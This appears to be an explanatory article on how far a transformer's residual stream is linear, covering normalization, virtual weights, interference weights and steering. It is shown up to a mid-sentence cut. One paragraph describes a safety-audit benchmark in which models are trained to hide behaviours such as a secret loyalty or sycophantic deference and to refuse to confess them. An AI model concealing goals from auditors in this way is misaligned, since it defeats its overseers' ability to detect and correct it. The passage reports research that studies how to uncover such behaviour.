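# How far the residual stream of a transformer behaves as an additive linear workspace

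## The residual stream and the senses in which it is linear

The residual stream is the running vector that a transformer keeps for each token of its input. Transformers, the neural networks behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, consist of a long series of blocks. Each block computes a vector and adds it to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of everything earlier blocks have added. Many tools of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, rely on this fact. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between blocks, with a "deeply linear structure".

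Other researchers contest the word "linear". In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt accepts that the stream is additive but denies that this significantly helps an analyst. Much of the disagreement arises because "linear" covers several claims of very different strength.

### From token to prediction

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table called the embedding holds a vector of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and that vector is the starting value of the stream at the token's position. Some designs add a second vector that encodes the position itself, as in the formal definition in *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025). According to Elhage and colleagues, d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

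The stream then passes through the layers, each of which has an attention block followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers, so 192 blocks add to the stream at every position.

Attention carries information from one position to another. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. At every position, a head multiplies the stream by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores a pair of positions by taking the dot product of one position's query with the other's key and dividing by the square root of the number of entries in the key. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, except that in a model that predicts text from left to right, later positions get a weight of zero. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix to get d numbers,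 and adds them to the stream.

An MLP block processes each position separately, computing W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ expands the vector x, typically to four times the width of the stream. The nonlinear function φ acts on each of the resulting numbers separately (the simplest common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero), and W₂ maps the result back to d numbers.

After the last block, the model multiplies the final stream by the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

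### The sum and the division

One step is missing from this account. Most current transformers are "pre-norm": a block takes its input from a rescaled copy of the stream, while the stream itself passes on untouched. If h(l) is the stream before block l, counting attention and MLP blocks separately, the update is

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(Norm(h(l)))

where F is the block and Norm the rescaling. (An attention block also takes in the normalized streams at other positions, which the formula leaves out.) Call the vector that block l adds its write, w(l). Applying the update over and over gives

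h(L) = h(0) + w(0) + w(1) + … + w(L−1)

with h(0) the embedding. This is the unrolled sum. Every write enters with a weight of exactly one, and no approximation is involved. The original transformer of 2017 normalized the stream itself after each addition, so the plain sum does not hold there.

It also does not hold, as written, in some of the newest models. In *GHC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe hyper-connections, which widen the stream into several parallel copies with learned mixing, and note that several recent large models have adopted a version. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the update in that model as X(l+1) = B X(l) + C F(A X(l)), where A, B and C are small matrices that depend partly on the input. Unrolling this still gives a sum of writes, but the weights on each write change from prompt to prompt. The training method forces the columns of B to sum to very nearly one, so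 adding up the parallel copies gives something close to an ordinary running total. However, the blocks read the mixture A X(l) rather than that total.

Kimi K3, an open model from 2026, departs further from the plain residual sum. Its announcement describes a component called Attention Residuals, which retrieves selectively from earlier layers instead of accumulating their outputs uniformly. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula. In the full version, each layer's input is a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs, with softmax weights specific to that layer, so the layers don't share a single running total. The argument about linearity developed around the plain pre-norm sum, and its conclusions don't carry over to these designs without extra work.

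The rescaling comes in two common forms, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets side by side:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the d coordinates of x, γ and β are learned vectors, ⊙ is coordinatewise multiplication, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean. Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed it in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, hypothesizing that this step is unnecessary. Their models performed about as well without it, and running time fell by 7 to 64 percent. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen model families use RMSNorm.

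Most of LayerNorm is compatible with a linear picture of the stream. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map that removes one direction from the vector, and multiplying by γ applies a diagonal matrix. An analyst can merge both into the weight matrix that is applied to the vector next, and fold β into that block's bias, without changing the model's outputs. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) handles the mean differently, using the fact that LayerNorm and RMSNorm agree on any vector whose mean is already zero. Removing the means from the embedding and every block's output weights in advance keeps the stream's mean at zero, which makes the subtraction unnecessary. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) gives a similar exact replacement wherever LayerNorm directly follows a linear layer.

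No fixed matrix can absorb the division, because the divisor, though a single number, depends on the whole stream and so on every write up to that point. Elhage and colleagues contrast this with batch normalization, which uses fixed estimates of mean and variance once training is over and therefore folds into the weights completely. They fold everything except the division and treat the divisor as a variable factor that reweights all the terms passing through a given read. They note that contributions traveling through different layers are scaled by different factors, which makes them hard to compare. Many later analyses record the divisor during one run of the model and treat it as a constant. This approach, called frozen normalization, makes the read linear for that one run.

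A toy case shows how the sum and the division interact. Take a stream with three coordinates, a model with one layer, and RMSNorm with γ equal to one everywhere. The embedding is (1, 1, 1), whose RMS is 1, so the attention block reads it unchanged. Suppose it writes (0, 0, 4). The stream is now (1, 1, 5), with an RMS of 3, and the MLP block reads (0.33, 0.33, 1.67). Suppose it writes (0, 4, 2). The final stream is (1, 5, 7):

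| Step | Vector added | Stream afterwards | RMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Attention | (0, 0, 4) | (1, 1, 5) | 3 |
| MLP | (0, 4, 2) | (1, 5, 7) | 5 |

The unembedding receives (0.2, 1, 1.4). If the row for the token "river" is (0, 0, 1) and the row for "bank" is (0, 1, 0), then "river" gets a logit of 1.4 and "bank" a logit of 1. With the divisor held fixed at 5, the logit for "river" is the sum of 0.2 from the embedding, 0.8 from attention and 0.4 from the MLP.

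### Four claims under one word

When researchers call the residual stream linear, they may mean any of these:

1. Additivity: the stream equals the embedding plus all earlier writes at that position.
2. Linear reads and writes: each block takes its input from the stream through a matrix and returns its output through a matrix.
3. Linear response: adding a vector to the stream changes later layers, or the output, in proportion to that vector.
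4. Stable directions: a direction that stands for something at one layer stands for the same thing at another.

Additivity follows from the architecture, so it holds exactly in any plain pre-norm transformer, whatever the model has learned. The dispute is about the other three claims, none of which follows from additivity.

The claim that blocks read from and write to the residual stream linearly comes closest to being true by construction. Li and colleagues write a block as F(u) = Φ(Norm(u) W_in) W_out, which has a matrix at each end. This form lets Elhage and colleagues multiply one block's output matrix by a later block's input matrix to get "virtual weights" between the two blocks. But Norm comes before the first matrix, and Φ, which contains the block's nonlinear computation, sits between the two matrices. Hewitt objects that starting with a matrix multiplication doesn't make a function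 any more linear. Both sides describe the block correctly, but they disagree about how useful the linear ends are to an analyst when the middle can compute nearly anything.

Linear response is a much stronger condition. Under it, doubling an added vector would double its effect downstream, and the effects of two added vectors would sum. Hewitt argues that adding a vector v to the stream at one layer does not change the stream at a later layer by v, or even by some simple function of v, because every block after the addition reads a different input and writes something different. He attributes this to the nonlinear function in the MLP, the normalization, and attention's interaction with other positions, and thinks the first two matter most.

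Normalization alone can make the logits respond nonlinearly to an addition to the stream. In the toy case, add a further (0, 0, 4) after the last block, so that only the final normalization and the unembedding remain. Additivity still holds exactly, and the stream becomes (1, 5, 11), but its RMS rises from 5 to 7. The logit for "river" rises from 1.4 to about 1.57, whereas keeping the divisor frozen at 5 would give 2.2. The logit for "bank" falls from 1 to about 0.71, although the added vector has no component in the coordinate that "bank" depends on. No addition along the third coordinate, however large, can raise the logit for "river" above √3, or about 1.73. A small enough addition would have a more nearly proportional effect, since any smooth function is approximately linear over small changes. How far a trained model departs from linearity therefore depends on the size of the addition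 and has to be measured.

The claim that directions are stable concerns what the vectors mean. Elhage and colleagues observe that information added by a block persists in its part of the stream unless a later block deletes it. This persistence follows from additivity, but additivity does not guarantee that later blocks use the same vector in the same way. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a middle layer may organise its information very differently from the format the output layer requires.

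Stable directions also require that concepts correspond to directions, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation in some settings and give a substantial list of counterexamples. Hewitt is right to leave it out of his argument, because it is a hypothesis about what training produces and the architecture does not determine whether it is true.

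### What the methods assume

The common interpretability methods lean on these claims to different degrees.

Direct logit attribution credits a block with the logits its write would produce under frozen normalization, as in the split of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 above. It requires additivity and a fixed divisor, but the blocks need not be linear, because it counts only what a write contributes straight to the output and ignores its effects on later blocks. The logit lens applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the stream at a middle layer and reads off the top-scoring words, as if the computation had stopped there. It therefore assumes that directions in the stream have the same meaning at that layer as at the last.

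A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that an analyst trains to predict some property of the input from the stream. Probing requires the least of any of these methods, only that the property is readable at the layer in question. For the same reason, a successful probe does not establish that the model uses what the probe found, as Barez and colleagues insist. A steering vector is a direction that the analyst adds to the stream during a run to change the model's behaviour. Steering depends on something like linear response, at least over the range of strengths in use.

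A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each residual stream activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Unlike the unrolled sum, which is exact and has one term per block, this sum has one term per active feature, leaves an error, and relies on the linear representation hypothesis. Additivity doesn't imply that hypothesis, since a model's residual stream could be exactly additive without containing such features.

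An attribution graph uses such dictionaries to map the linear influences among learned features on one prompt, from the input tokens to the output. Some parts of the computation would make these influences nonlinear, so the analyst holds those parts fixed at the values recorded on that prompt.

These assumptions matter most in a safety audit, which searches inside a model for goals or knowledge that its outputs may not show. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for practising such searches. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or a habit of deferring to users, and was then trained not to confess it when asked. An AI agent investigates the models through ordinary conversation and can also be given tools that work on the residual stream, including the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors.

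Their set-up shows where the claims about linearity matter. To make a steering vector, they subtract the layer 40 activations for one kind of prompt from those for a contrasting kind, then add the difference at every token position. For the logit lens, they read the stream at layer 50 and keep only the positions where the reading differs from the model's final prediction by more than a threshold. This filter is reasonable because an auditor learns little from a reading that repeats the output. But it can keep both positions where the model holds something it does not express and positions where directions at layer 50 do not yet mean what they will mean at the final layer.

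## The case for a shared linear channel

Because the stream is a sum, an analyst can follow each write separately to every later block that reads it. Elhage and colleagues base their method on this. They see the stream only as a channel, so they focus on the weight matrices that write to it and read from it. If this method works, an analyst can work out much of a transformer's wiring from its weights, without running the model on any text.

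### Virtual weights and paths

Suppose the neurons of an early MLP block have activations a, and the block writes W_O a to the residual stream, where W_O is its output matrix. This write contributes W_I W_O a to the inputs of the neurons in a later block with input matrix W_I. The entries of W_I W_O are the virtual weights, one for each pair of neurons, and they don't depend on how many blocks lie in between. For example, if an early neuron writes along (0, 0, 1) and a later neuron reads along (0, 0.6, 0.8), the virtual weight between them is 0.8, so one unit of activation in the first neuron adds 0.8 to the input of the second, before normalization rescales it.

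An attention head averages over positions using weights called its attention pattern, A. The head's value and output matrices multiply into a single matrix, W_OV, which maps what the head reads to what it writes. Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice, first to record every attention pattern and then with those patterns held fixed. On the second run, a transformer with only attention blocks is a linear function of its input tokens, if we ignore normalization.

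That function splits into paths. Let t_i be a vector with a one in the entry for the token at position i and zeros elsewhere, W_E the embedding and W_U the unembedding. A model with no layers has logits W_U W_E t_i. It has access only to the current token, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer of heads, the logits at position i become

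W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A_ij(h) W_U W_OV(h) W_E t_j

where h runs over the heads and j over the positions up to i. Every term is a complete route from an input token to the logits. A second layer multiplies the routes, because each of its heads reads a stream that already contains the first layer's writes. With 12 heads per layer there is one direct route, 24 routes through a single head and 144 through a head in each layer.

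In the one-layer model, the expansion gives each head a table of how much attending to one token raises the logit of another. The table has about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000, but the largest are often easy to interpret. By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copy earlier tokens. Some of the model's odd mistakes can also be explained from the weights. One matrix product determines where a head attends and a separate one determines the effect of attending there, so a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

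The programme's best-known discovery, found in the two-layer model, is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. A first-layer head copies information about each token to the next position. A second-layer head builds its keys from that information, so its query for the current token matches positions just after an earlier occurrence of the same token. It then copies the token at the matched position into the prediction. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head's output enters another's keys. Q-composition and V-composition are the equivalents for queries and values. The mechanism still works on repeated random tokens, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help. Elhage's team later found a bug in the code behind their diagram of which heads compose. The corrected version kept the main link but showed additional ones, with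 two of the induction heads also relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

These results come from a simplified setting. The main analysis omits MLP blocks, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues call this a major weakness. Virtual weights can connect one MLP block to the next, but no fixed matrix can represent a path through the nonlinear function inside a block. They also omit biases, which is harmless because a coordinate that always equals one can replace them. Their models did use normalization, which the analysis absorbs into the adjacent weights except for the division. The linear expansion also treats the attention patterns as given, although they depend nonlinearly on the stream.

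### A crowded channel

An attention head reads and writes through only 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that may have thousands. Two heads can therefore use separate subspaces and barely affect each other, or share a subspace and communicate across many layers. Elhage and colleagues also infer that the stream's coordinate axes have no special meaning, because rotating the stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

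At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier blocks outnumber the residual stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1, and so do the neurons in later blocks. The stream has too few dimensions to give each neuron its own orthogonal direction, so Elhage and colleagues conclude that neurons communicate in superposition, meaning that the stream carries more signals than it has dimensions because their directions overlap.

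With so little room in the residual stream, it would help if some blocks removed content that later blocks no longer need. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some do. Some neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights, so they subtract the direction they detect. Some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and write back a negative version of what they read.

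In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a clear case of later attention heads removing an earlier head's output from the residual stream of a four-layer model. They measured how much of one first-layer head's output remained in the stream at each later point. Nearly all of it remained until the third layer, where six of the eight attention heads wrote in the opposite direction and removed about 91 percent of it. To test the cause, they subtracted this output from the value inputs of those six heads alone. With that change, 91 percent of the output remained after the third layer's attention block, compared with 12 percent normally, so the six heads were responding to the output itself.

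This was one head in one small model, and the wider evidence is less direct. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models. Neurons that reinforce the direction they detect dominate the early-middle layers, while later layers tend more towards neurons that weaken it. That fits with deletion, but weights alone can't establish that a model deletes any particular write.

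Deletion can also make direct logit attribution misleading, because the method takes one term of the sum as a component's effect on the output even when a later term cancels most of it. On a prompt ending "either on the top or on the", the first-layer head in Janiak and colleagues' model appears to favour "bottom" over "top". When they replaced that head's input with unrelated text, its apparent contribution stayed the same, so the head could not have been using the prompt. On average, the six later heads cancel about 61 percent of that contribution.

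### Mapping a whole model

Elhage and colleagues applied their measure of composition to a few heads at a time. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extends it to every possible writer and reader in a model, including neurons, the embedding and the unembedding. For a writer with matrix W and a reader with matrix R, the coupling coefficient is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 if the reader ignores every direction the writer uses, and 1 if both use the same single direction. For two neurons it is the absolute cosine between the writer's output weights and the reader's input weights. If the orientation of one side is random, the average of C² is exactly 1/d, where d is the width of the stream, which gives all 18 types of connection a common baseline. An earlier ranking by Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira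 (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compares only the directions of heads' subspaces. Wang's coefficient also counts how strongly each head uses each direction.

In K-composition, one attention head's output feeds into a later head's keys. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, 55 percent of head pairs have K-composition coupling at least two standard deviations above the baseline and 34 percent at least two below, compared with 2 percent on each side before training. Pairs below the baseline use subspaces closer to perpendicular than chance would produce, as the channel view would predict if heads learn to avoid interfering with each other. For V-composition, where the output feeds into the later head's values, 65 percent of pairs are at least two standard deviations below the baseline. In two models from the Pythia family,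 whose training checkpoints are public, the strong couplings appear within the first thousand steps, and most of the separation between subspaces develops later.

So many head pairs are far from the random baseline that beating it is a poor way to identify connections. Wang therefore compares each head pair with others of the same type and the same distance apart in layers, and selects 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections at an expected false discovery rate of 5 percent. Most neuron pairs are about as aligned as random directions, but 2,066 have a cosine of 0.5 or more, which essentially no random directions would reach. On ordinary text, the activations of these 2,066 pairs have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

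The causal test uses induction, because its circuit is already known. A clustering algorithm, working only from the selected connections, put 30 of the model's 144 heads into a group that contains all five heads with the clearest induction behaviour. Wang then gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy and measured how much better it predicted the copy. The measure is loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, in units called nats. Normally loss falls from 12.6 nats on the first block to 0.2 on the second. Wang froze groups of heads at their average output and recorded how much of this gain disappeared:

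| Heads frozen in GPT-2 small | Number | Gain lost | Gain lost with matched random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| The rest of the group | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| The whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The middle row is the most impressive. None of its 25 heads is among the five that behavioural tests identified, yet analysing the weights put them in the right group, and freezing them together removes most of the ability.

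The result holds up well in GPT-2 medium and less well elsewhere. In Pythia-2.8B the group contains 443 of 1,024 heads, and a group that large is weak evidence of specific wiring. In GPT-Neo-125M, freezing random heads does nearly as much damage as freezing the group. Wang also tested only this one group, so the functions of the others are unknown. The map shows which connections the weights permit, and an input may use few of them. The varying divisor does not change the ranking of writers into any one reader, but it can change the strength of chains across several layers.

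In a second experiment, Wang uses the couplings to choose two directions and deletes them from the stream at every layer. This removes 82 to 96 percent of the induction gain in six models, while deleting two random directions removes at most 3 percent. The side effects are moderate in the three GPT-2 models, where loss on ordinary text rises by 1.3 to 3.4 nats, but in the Pythia models it rises by 8 to 10 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, so the Pythia models have lost nearly all their ability to predict text, and their drop in induction is not evidence that the two directions are specific to induction.

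### Connections that do no useful work

Anthropic, where the framework began, also raised the most serious difficulty for reading weights. Researchers prefer to compute virtual weights between learned features, which are easier to interpret than single neurons because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. But features must also share the stream. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the virtual weight between two features includes a contribution from every other feature whose direction overlaps with theirs.

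For example, suppose a two-dimensional stream carries three features whose directions are spread evenly, 120 degrees apart. A later block is meant to read each feature and pass it on unchanged, using the same directions. The virtual weight from each feature to itself is 1, as intended, but the weight between any two different features is −0.5. The task doesn't require these connections between features. They exist because three directions cannot all be orthogonal in two dimensions.

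In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights and study them in small networks that pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. When they trained two networks from different random starts, the useful weights were positive in both, while the interference weights were unrelated. In a more realistic variant, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not separate the two kinds. They consider interference a possible "fundamental bottleneck" for understanding whole models, and say that avoiding it was a main reason for developing attribution graphs, which explain one prompt at a time. They think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced.

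In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then looked for the problem in a trained transformer with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and no normalization. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder, a trained substitute that computes the block's output from learned features, and kept the remaining error as a separate correction. Multiplying out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits gave 331 million virtual weights.

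One of these virtual weights connects the token "IN" to the logits. Its largest value favours "utions" as the next token, a continuation that never occurs in the training data. This path has no learned features or nonlinear function before the logits. The virtual weight describes the model's computation exactly, but it is useless for finding out what the model has learned.

To sort the weights, Turner and colleagues use two measures. Effectiveness estimates how far removing a weight would shift the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that acts directly on the logit of token j, it is

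½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

where s is the activation at the weight's source, p_j is the probability the model gives to token j, and E is the average over the training text. A large weight scores low if its target is never a plausible next token when its source is active. This is the case for "utions", whose effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so it is negative for a weight that makes predictions worse. It is the more direct measure but costs far more to compute, so they estimated it for samples of weights.

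Ranking virtual weights by effectiveness often makes a single token or feature much easier to interpret. For the token "IN", it brings plausible upper-case continuations to the top. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, and the best of them exceeded any harmful weight in effectiveness by at least a factor of ten. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range. Ranking by raw size sometimes works too, as with a feature that responds to Chinese text, whose largest virtual weights are already sensible.

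Individual weights can also mislead when their effects cancel. One feature in the model is active on newlines in computer code, but its largest positive inputs come from token positions. A second set of position inputs, arriving through attention, almost exactly cancels them, leaving a roughly constant offset. Someone who looked only at the first set would wrongly conclude that position controls the feature.

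Filtering does not make the whole model readable. Removing the least effective 70 percent of virtual weights raises the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raises it by 0.07 but still leaves about 50 million weights for a model with 2.9 million parameters. Keeping only 1 percent, which would roughly match the original parameter count, badly damages performance. A better filter would probably not change this much, because 47.6 percent of the weights in a larger sample had positive average helpfulness. The most hopeful figure is that about 2.4 percent of the weights carry 90 percent of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights, and it assumes that the effects of removing many weights add up.

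In the toy networks of Olah and colleagues, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learned which weights to keep so well that the filtered network had a lower loss than the original. Interference could not be separated as cleanly in the language model, and Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying it is "necessary but not sufficient" for reading a model's circuits from its weights.

Filtering also gives up part of the appeal of virtual weights, since both measures require running the model on a large body of text. So does an earlier remedy, which reweights each connection by how often its two features are active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that this makes the result depend on the choice of dataset. Wang's map avoids that dependence, but it scores connections by geometry alone. Although a causal test supports its induction group, most of its other connections lack that support,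 and the "utions" example is a good reason not to assume they are useful.

Turner and colleagues blame the basis, the set of tokens and features between which they computed the weights. They suspect the same model would look much sparser with better-chosen units, such as groups of tokens that behave alike. Another option is to decompose the weight matrices directly instead of starting from features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that one such method recovers known mechanisms in toy models, but whether it can separate intended connections from interference is still unknown.

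## The case that additivity gives no leverage

Even a perfect map of virtual weights would not predict what happens when an analyst changes the residual stream. Steering and editing with sparse autoencoders both depend on that prediction, because they add a vector partway through the model to get a particular result. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt argues that additivity gives no significant help in predicting the effects of such changes.

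### Hewitt's argument

Hewitt starts by asking what the stream is linear in. The writes at one position, starting with the embedding, form the columns of a matrix H. The unrolled sum is H times a vector of ones, so the stream is a linear function of the list of writes.

Adding a vector v to the stream at layer q changes the input to every later block. The columns of H up to layer q stay the same and the later ones change, giving a new matrix H′. The later stream is H′ times the all-ones vector, plus v, and additivity provides no way to work out H′.

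In a network without residual connections, each layer's output replaces the previous one. The current state is still a weighted sum of all the outputs so far, with a weight of one on the latest and zero on the rest. If such a sum were enough to make transformers "deeply linear", every other neural network would be deeply linear too.

Hewitt concludes that the architecture is no reason to trust a method before seeing its results. The logit lens, for instance, would be valid a priori only if the layers from the middle of the model to the end formed a linear map, which they don't. Methods have to be judged by their results, such as whether steering works better than prompting or redoing the reinforcement learning.

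He grants that predictions are log-linear in the last layer, meaning that the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is a linear function of the vector that the unembedding receives. That vector is the stream after the final normalization, which involves a division, so the logarithm is not a linear function of the stream before normalization. He also grants that additive edits often work, and guesses that residual connections make it easier for training to find functions that use the additive flow of information. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) offers a related hypothesis, that residual connections let training form ensembles of shallow sub-networks, which avoid depending heavily on any single path.

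### One normalization and one ReLU

A small example shows what H′ can do. The stream is (1, 5, −7), and the next block is an MLP with a single neuron. The block applies RMSNorm, the neuron applies a ReLU to the third coordinate, and the block adds the result to the second coordinate of the stream. The added vector v is (0, 0, 18).

| Vector added | Stream | RMS | Third coordinate, normalized | Neuron's activation |
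|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 5, −7) | 5 | −1.40 | 0 |
| v/4 | (1, 5, −2.5) | 3.28 | −0.76 | 0 |
| v/2 | (1, 5, 2) | 3.16 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| v | (1, 5, 11) | 7 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 2v | (1, 5, 29) | 17 | 1.71 | 1.71 |

Adding a quarter of v has no effect on the neuron, because the ReLU still returns zero. Going from half of v to all of it multiplies the activation by 2.5. Doubling v then raises the activation by only 9 percent, because the divisor grows almost as fast as the coordinate. Without the division, the same doubling would raise the activation from 11 to 29. The ReLU makes the response more than proportional and the normalization makes it less, and which effect is larger depends on the stream's value.

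### What the identity connection preserves

The third coordinate supports the best reply to Hewitt. Adding v changes the stream after the block by (0, 1.57, 18), and adding 2v changes it by (0, 1.71, 36). The block's response is far from proportional, but v itself is preserved exactly because the block adds to the stream instead of replacing it. In a network without residual connections, v would survive only in whatever the next layer computed from it. Hewitt's comparison shows that being a weighted sum is uninformative, but it does not show that the two kinds of network treat an added vector alike. Their weights differ, and the residual network carries v forward with a weight of one.

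The same fact appears in the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a layer's output responds to a tiny change in its input. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) writes it as J = I + ∂f/∂h, where I is the identity matrix and f the block's write. For larger changes, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the logits after steering with strength α as

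logits = W_U Norm(h + αv + R(α))

where h is the stream at the steered layer and R(α) collects everything that later blocks write. This is exact, and it shows how much the reply concedes. The αv term is linear, but R(α) can bend in any way the later blocks allow. It does stay bounded, because those blocks read a normalized stream. At extreme strengths αv therefore swamps everything else, and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

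Later blocks can also cancel v. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers tend to partly cancel what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine between neighbouring writes is about −0.2, so if the two are equally long, the second removes a fifth of the first. Among the 50 strongest directions in a write, the next layer tends either to erase a direction completely or to reinforce it by about half, although these 50 hold only a little over 15 percent of the write's variance. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the cancellation pattern, and in OLMo 7B it appeared only during training, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

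Cancellation weakens the reply to Hewitt, but it may be predictable. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's write from zero to twice its normal size, the next layer's opposition, measured by the cosine, grew almost linearly.

Hewitt overgeneralizes when he denies that an MLP block's write is linear even in its own neuron activations. He bases this on a formula for the block, Norm(W₂ σ(W₁x)), that normalizes the output. A standard pre-norm block normalizes the input instead, so its write is exactly linear in the activations, and virtual weights between neurons depend on this linearity. Some models also normalize block outputs, and his objection holds only for them. His main argument still holds, because the activations depend nonlinearly on the stream.

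He also dismisses the fact that a block ignores any direction its input matrix maps to zero, because an MLP's matrix is usually large enough that it maps none to zero. That is fair for MLPs but less so for attention heads, since a head reads only a small subspace and most other directions can affect it only through the shared divisor.

### How nearly proportional the response is

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) computes an exact linear equivalent of the whole model for any single prompt. The equivalence holds only at that input, so it doesn't show what an added vector would do.

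*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) tested whether a layer responds to small changes in the same way on different prompts. It compared the dominant directions of 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. Similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers. In the middle layers, where analysts often steer, it was only about 0.5, even among related prompts.

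The effect of a change also depends on its size. In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random noise to one layer of LLaMA-2-7B and tracked the resulting error, as a share of the stream's size, through later layers. When they added noise at 1 percent of the stream's size to a middle or late layer, the error shrank with depth. When they reduced the noise to 0.01 percent, keeping the same direction and layer, the error grew. If the later layers responded linearly, the error would follow the same pattern at both sizes. But the smaller noise is below the rounding error of the 16-bit formats in which such models usually run, and rounding could itself make the error grow. Jing and colleagues rule out a numerical artifact because the transition between the two patterns is smooth, which is weak evidence unless they ran the model at higher precision.

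Larger changes can make the output jump suddenly. In *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) gradually moved GPT-2 Large's early activation from its value on one prompt to its value on another that differed only in the last token. For some pairs of prompts, the output changed at a fairly constant rate. For others, it barely moved, switched abruptly partway, and then barely moved again. The plateaus on either side of the switch became flatter with every layer between the edit and the measurement. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found no such stable regions in untrained models, and found that the boundaries between regions were sharper in larger models.

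Hewitt names the MLP's nonlinearity and the normalization as the main causes, and the evidence points more to the MLP. The plateaus vanished when Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the MLP outputs, but persisted in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small did not make linear estimates of edits to the stream any more accurate. Neither of the results without LayerNorm fully rules out normalization as a cause, since fine-tuning may have moved its role into the MLPs.

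Linear response also requires that the effects of two vectors add up. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six models by pushing an early activation toward one concept, toward another, or toward a mixture, and recording how far it had to move before the later stream changed substantially. They summarize the results with an exponent p, fitted so that

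(x₁/t₁)^p + (x₂/t₂)^p = 1

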